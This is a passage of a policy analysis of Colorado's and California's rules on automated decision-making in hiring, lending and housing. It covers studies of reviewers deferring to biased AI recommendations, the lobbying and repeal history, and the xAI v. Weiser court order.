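Recent experiments give some reason to doubt both states' assumption that a person with the right authority and knowledge will notice when software is wrong.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations with recommendations from a simulated AI system. The researchers controlled the quality of the CVs and varied the candidates' apparent race. Without AI, or with recommendations that showed no racial preference, participants chose candidates from each group at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some participants followed biased recommendations even when they thought the advice was poor or unimportant.

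These participants were not necessarily recruiters, and trained reviewers might do better, but *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni, Charisi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem among professionals. In its experiment on hiring and lending, about 1,400 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

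Participants in both experiments were making first decisions, not reviewing appeals, and nobody had told them that anything was wrong. The tenant in the first lease example, by contrast, can show the reviewer evidence that investigators cleared her. Both studies also measured bias, which is harder to spot in a single file than a false eviction record. The results therefore apply most directly to recruiters who approve or reject people with a score in front of them. They are also worrying for the tenant in the second lease example, who has no new document and can only say that the prediction is wrong.

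Colorado's ban on AI assistance would not fully protect her, because the reviewer can still see the original prediction before reading her payment record. The August draft does not require reviewers to look at the evidence before the prediction, and California's appeal conditions require them to analyse the output.

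## Who opposed the rules, and what was removed?

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 Colorado act "with reservations" and asked industry to help "fine tune the provisions" before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). The bill had passed the Senate 28–7 and the House 41–22, with about half a dozen House Democrats voting against it, according to *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* in The Sum & Substance, a business news site. A week after the signing, a coalition of business groups complained to Polis in AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024) that most of their objections "remain unaddressed".

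### Colorado's failed amendments

On 28 April 2025, Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 act, introduced a bill to soften it. The bill would have removed the act's central duty to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law*. The Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025) shows that a committee voted 5–2 a week later to postpone the bill indefinitely, which killed it.

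The same day, Polis asked legislators in a letter to delay the act until January 2027. Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce the act, also signed, as did Denver's mayor and three members of Congress, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). The next day, Representative William Lindstedt proposed a delay in the House, arguing that people would otherwise lose their jobs. The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* describes "a frenzied 90 minutes of maneuvering", but the attempt failed.

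Polis tried again in August, at a special session he had called mainly to fill a $750 million budget gap, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025). Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* reports four competing bills and more than 150 lobbyists. One bill would have repealed the act. Rodriguez's bill started as a complete rewrite, but legislators could not agree on it and reduced it to a delay of the act's effective date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The House briefly preferred October, then passed the June date 48–14, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado's AI Act* (2025).

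That autumn, legislators, the governor's office, the attorney general's office and other interested parties formed a working group. The group published a draft on 17 March 2026, although its members said the text needed more work, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the draft would make a developer liable for discriminatory results if its customer used the system as designed, and the customer liable if it had modified the system or used it in a way the developer did not intend.

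### The lawsuit, and why it still matters

On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Weiser in federal court to block the 2024 act. xAI made six constitutional claims, including free speech, due process and equal protection. On 24 April the United States joined the case on xAI's side. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) reports that this was the first time the federal government had joined a challenge to a state AI law.

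The federal government argued that the act's attempt to prevent discrimination was itself discriminatory. For example, the act required companies to monitor their systems' results for different racial groups, and the government said some differences would always appear. Companies that feared liability would then adjust their systems to remove the differences, which would mean treating people differently by race.

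The last step of the government's argument is the weakest. A lender that finds a disparity might trace it to a faulty data source and fix that without adjusting anyone's score by race. The act also required reasonable care, not equal results. The government had a stronger argument about the act's definition of discrimination, which exempted uses of AI meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". No court has ruled on either argument.

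Weiser agreed to pause enforcement while the legislature worked on a replacement, and the court issued an order on 27 April. Its full text, in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), has two parts that affect the 2026 act:

- The attorney general may not investigate or sue over violations of the 2024 act, "or any legislation replacing or amending" it from the same legislative session, until the court has ruled on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The ban covers every violation up to 14 days after that ruling.
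- xAI must file that request within 28 days of the final adoption of the rules that implement the 2024 act or its replacement.

The 2026 act comes from the same session, so the order covers it. The wording does not limit the order to violations by xAI. xAI has until 17 December to file if the attorney general's adoption of the rules on 19 November counts as final, and longer if it does not.

If the court rules on 31 March 2027, for example, the attorney general could act only on violations after 14 April. If a Denver landlord refuses a renter on 4 January and never sends the explanation due by 3 February, the attorney general might never be able to penalise the missed deadline, unless the court changes the order. The landlord still has a duty to explain the refusal, but it may be unenforceable for the first few months of 2027.

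The case was still open in mid-November, and the only new filing since April concerned a lawyer's withdrawal. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) points out that the replacement law removed many of the disputed provisions, which could make some or all of xAI's claims moot. xAI could still amend its complaint to challenge what remains, such as the requirement that developers give their customers documentation. If it drops the case instead, the order should also end.

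### Fourteen days in May

Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May 2026. The Senate passed it 34–1 on 7 May, the House passed an amended version 57–6 on 9 May, and the Senate accepted the changes 34–1 on 12 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed the bill on 14 May.

Those margins are much wider than in 2024, and the bill also had support from outside business. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists the witnesses at the bill's first hearing. Supporters included the Colorado Technology Association, the state's hospital association, the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, a disability coalition and the main teachers' union. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, Consumer Reports and two labour groups wanted amendments. No witness opposed the bill outright.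 One likely reason is that consumer groups had seen the 2024 act nearly repealed and preferred a weaker act that would take effect.

### What Colorado removed and added

The repeal removed four duties:

- **Reasonable care.** Developers and deployers no longer have a specific duty to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination.
- **Risk-management programmes.** Deployers no longer need a formal policy for finding and reducing that risk.
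- **Impact assessments.** Deployers no longer have to assess each high-risk system every year.
- **Reports to the attorney general.** Companies no longer have to report discrimination that they discover in their own systems.

These duties could have revealed problems that an individual is unlikely to see. Suppose a lender's software wrongly rejects 12% of qualified applicants from one ethnic group and 6% of those from another. Each rejected applicant sees only their own refusal, and a correct explanation of it may reveal nothing about the pattern. The 2024 act would have required the lender to look for the difference, but under the 2026 act it can wait until someone sues under anti-discrimination law, and that person will first need some reason to suspect discrimination.

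The 2026 act also removed legal services from the list of covered decisions, but it extended the law in other ways. The 2024 act applied to AI systems, while the 2026 act covers any computation on personal data that meets its tests, so it might cover a simple points formula. In comments for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw asked the attorney general to confirm that the act does not cover fixed cut-offs and "if-then" rules, which suggests that businesses are unsure whether it does.

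The 2026 act also removed two of the 2024 act's exemptions. The first excused many firms with fewer than 50 employees from risk programmes and impact assessments. The 2026 act dropped those duties too, so the main new burden on small firms is keeping records. The second exemption treated banks as compliant if their regulators already examined them under equivalent AI guidance. EPIC still objects that many of the industries most likely to use automated decisions are exempt.

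Levi and Ghaemmaghami describe the right to human review as new in 2026, but the 2024 act already had one, without the cost limit.

### What California removed

The CPPA's drafts of 2023 and its formal proposal of November 2024 went well beyond decisions about jobs, loans and homes. They would have regulated the profiling of workers, students and people in public places, the use of personal data to train some systems, and behavioural advertising, in which a company chooses adverts based on what someone has read, bought or searched for.

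The agency's board voted 4–1 in November 2024 to start the formal process. Alastair Mactaggart, who had led the campaign for the ballot measure that created the agency, cast the dissenting vote. He thought the proposal went too far beyond privacy.

The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar objection. It argued that voters had asked the agency to protect privacy, not to regulate AI. It also cited the agency's own economic assessment, which put the direct cost of the whole package at about $3.5 billion in the first year. Some state legislators agreed that AI policy was their job. In April 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the agency to warn that the rules could have unintended consequences and impose large costs on the state's technology industry.

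The board agreed to major cuts in May 2025 and adopted the final text 5–0 on 24 July. Apart from narrowing the definition of ADMT to exclude most software that only advises a person, it removed:

- behavioural advertising;
- the definition of artificial intelligence and references to it;
- the opt-out rights over workplace, school and public profiling, and over the training of systems; and
- insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services from the list of significant decisions.

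Businesses may still have to write a risk assessment for some of the profiling and training, but the people affected have no automated decision-making technology (ADMT) rights over it.

Agency staff estimated that the changes would cut the first-year cost of the ADMT rules by 83%, from $834 million to $143 million. They also expected the rules to no longer apply to about 90% of the businesses originally covered. Since the number of businesses fell by more than the cost did, the saving came from covering fewer companies, not from a lower average cost for those that remained.

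### How good were the objections?

Cost was the opponents' most concrete argument, and California's estimates show that it was a serious one. But the $3.5 billion figure also included cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. The ADMT rules accounted for $834 million, less than a quarter of the total, so the total was a poor guide to the cost of giving people notices and appeals. Compliance estimates also leave out what wrong decisions cost the people who are refused. For example, a family that loses a flat because of someone else's eviction record may have to pay for weeks in temporary housing.

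Opponents also complained that the duties were vague. xAI argued that key provisions of the 2024 act were unconstitutionally vague, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains. "Reasonable care" is a familiar standard in negligence law, and courts have long applied it to drivers and doctors, but no court had applied it to a hiring algorithm. A small company could reasonably have worried about being the first test case. The 2026 act does not solve this problem because it relies on "materially influence" and "commercially reasonable" instead. CCIA has complained that the act's "broad statutory language" creates uncertainty and could discourage innovation.

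The argument that the California agency lacked authority was strong for some provisions and weak for others. Voters explicitly told the agency to write rules on opting out of automated decisions, and that instruction seems to cover a program that rejects job applicants. The agency's authority over behavioural advertising is more doubtful. The CCPA already lets people opt out of advertising based on their activity across different companies' sites, and the agency's draft would have extended that right to a company's use of its own customers' data. The board could have dropped advertising on these grounds and kept the wider definition of ADMT.

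Businesses also want the two states' rules to match each other and existing federal law. CCIA warned of "multi-jurisdictional compliance fragmentation" and asked Colorado to move closer to California's test. A national employer would find one test easier, but the cuts increased some of the differences between the states. California's 2024 proposal covered insurance, as Colorado's rules do, but California's final rules do not.

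Consumer groups replied that the cuts removed the parts that would have prevented harm. EPIC called the duties that Colorado repealed "important safety and testing requirements", and Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, opposed the agency's retreat. Their case is strongest on impact assessments. A company can fully disclose a bad decision and still repeat the mistake with other people, so notices are a poor substitute for testing. The sponsors of the 2026 act defended it as a compromise. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), Rodriguez said that people refused a job or a home deserve to know the criteria and correct mistakes, and that the bill let them do so without being "onerous" for business.

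### Did outside pressure cause the changes?

In their summary, Levi and Ghaemmaghami describe Colorado's repeal as a response to complaints from industry and the federal government, but further down they say only that it was "likely" a response. The more cautious version fits the record better.

Industry's influence is well documented. Polis asked for changes on the day he signed the 2024 act, and he, Rodriguez and the technology industry had agreed to negotiate them. The federal government's influence is less clear. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that criticised Colorado's act by name and created a task force to challenge state AI laws. By then the working group had convened. It published its draft three weeks before xAI sued, and the sponsors say SB 26-189 enacts many of the group's recommendations. The lawsuit therefore cannot explain the basic design of the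 new act. It may have helped the bill pass quickly, but the end of the legislative session and the 2024 act's approaching start date of 30 June would have helped too.

Colorado's officials were also divided. EPIC notes that Polis supported a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation, while Weiser joined 39 other attorneys general in opposing it. Yet both had asked to delay the 2024 act, so asking for a delay is not good evidence that someone opposed regulation altogether.

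In California, Newsom's letter arrived about a week before the board approved the cuts, but the board had already discussed many of them at a meeting in early April, so the timing doesn't show that he caused them. His letter probably did make it harder for the board to change its mind. The agency's official explanation for narrowing the definition of ADMT was partly that businesses would find it simpler to implement. That fits Consumer Watchdog's view that the agency gave in to industry, but the board may also have decided that its first proposal was too broad.

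### The request for another year

Businesses were still asking for more time in October 2026. Technology, banking and other groups told Weiser that Colorado's draft rules conflicted with existing laws and left too little time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The US Chamber wanted the rules' obligations to begin at least twelve months after final publication. Failing that, Crenshaw asked Weiser to phase in the obligations or write his promise of lenient enforcement into the rules.

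The Chamber fairly complained that companies had only a few weeks between the final text and the start date. Crenshaw also objected that the department had published no quantitative estimate of the rules' cost. However, the Colorado Attorney General told the public that anyone could request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the proposed rules' publication.

Weiser kept the start date and promised only to focus on the worst violations at first. He probably had little choice about the date, because the legislature set it in the act. He could perhaps have delayed the requirements that his own rules add, such as the deadlines for human review, but companies would still have had to offer the review.

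Unlike that promise, the April court order binds the attorney general, including whoever succeeds Weiser in January. Until the court rules on xAI's request or ends the case, the order protects companies more than the promise does, because it covers even the worst violations.
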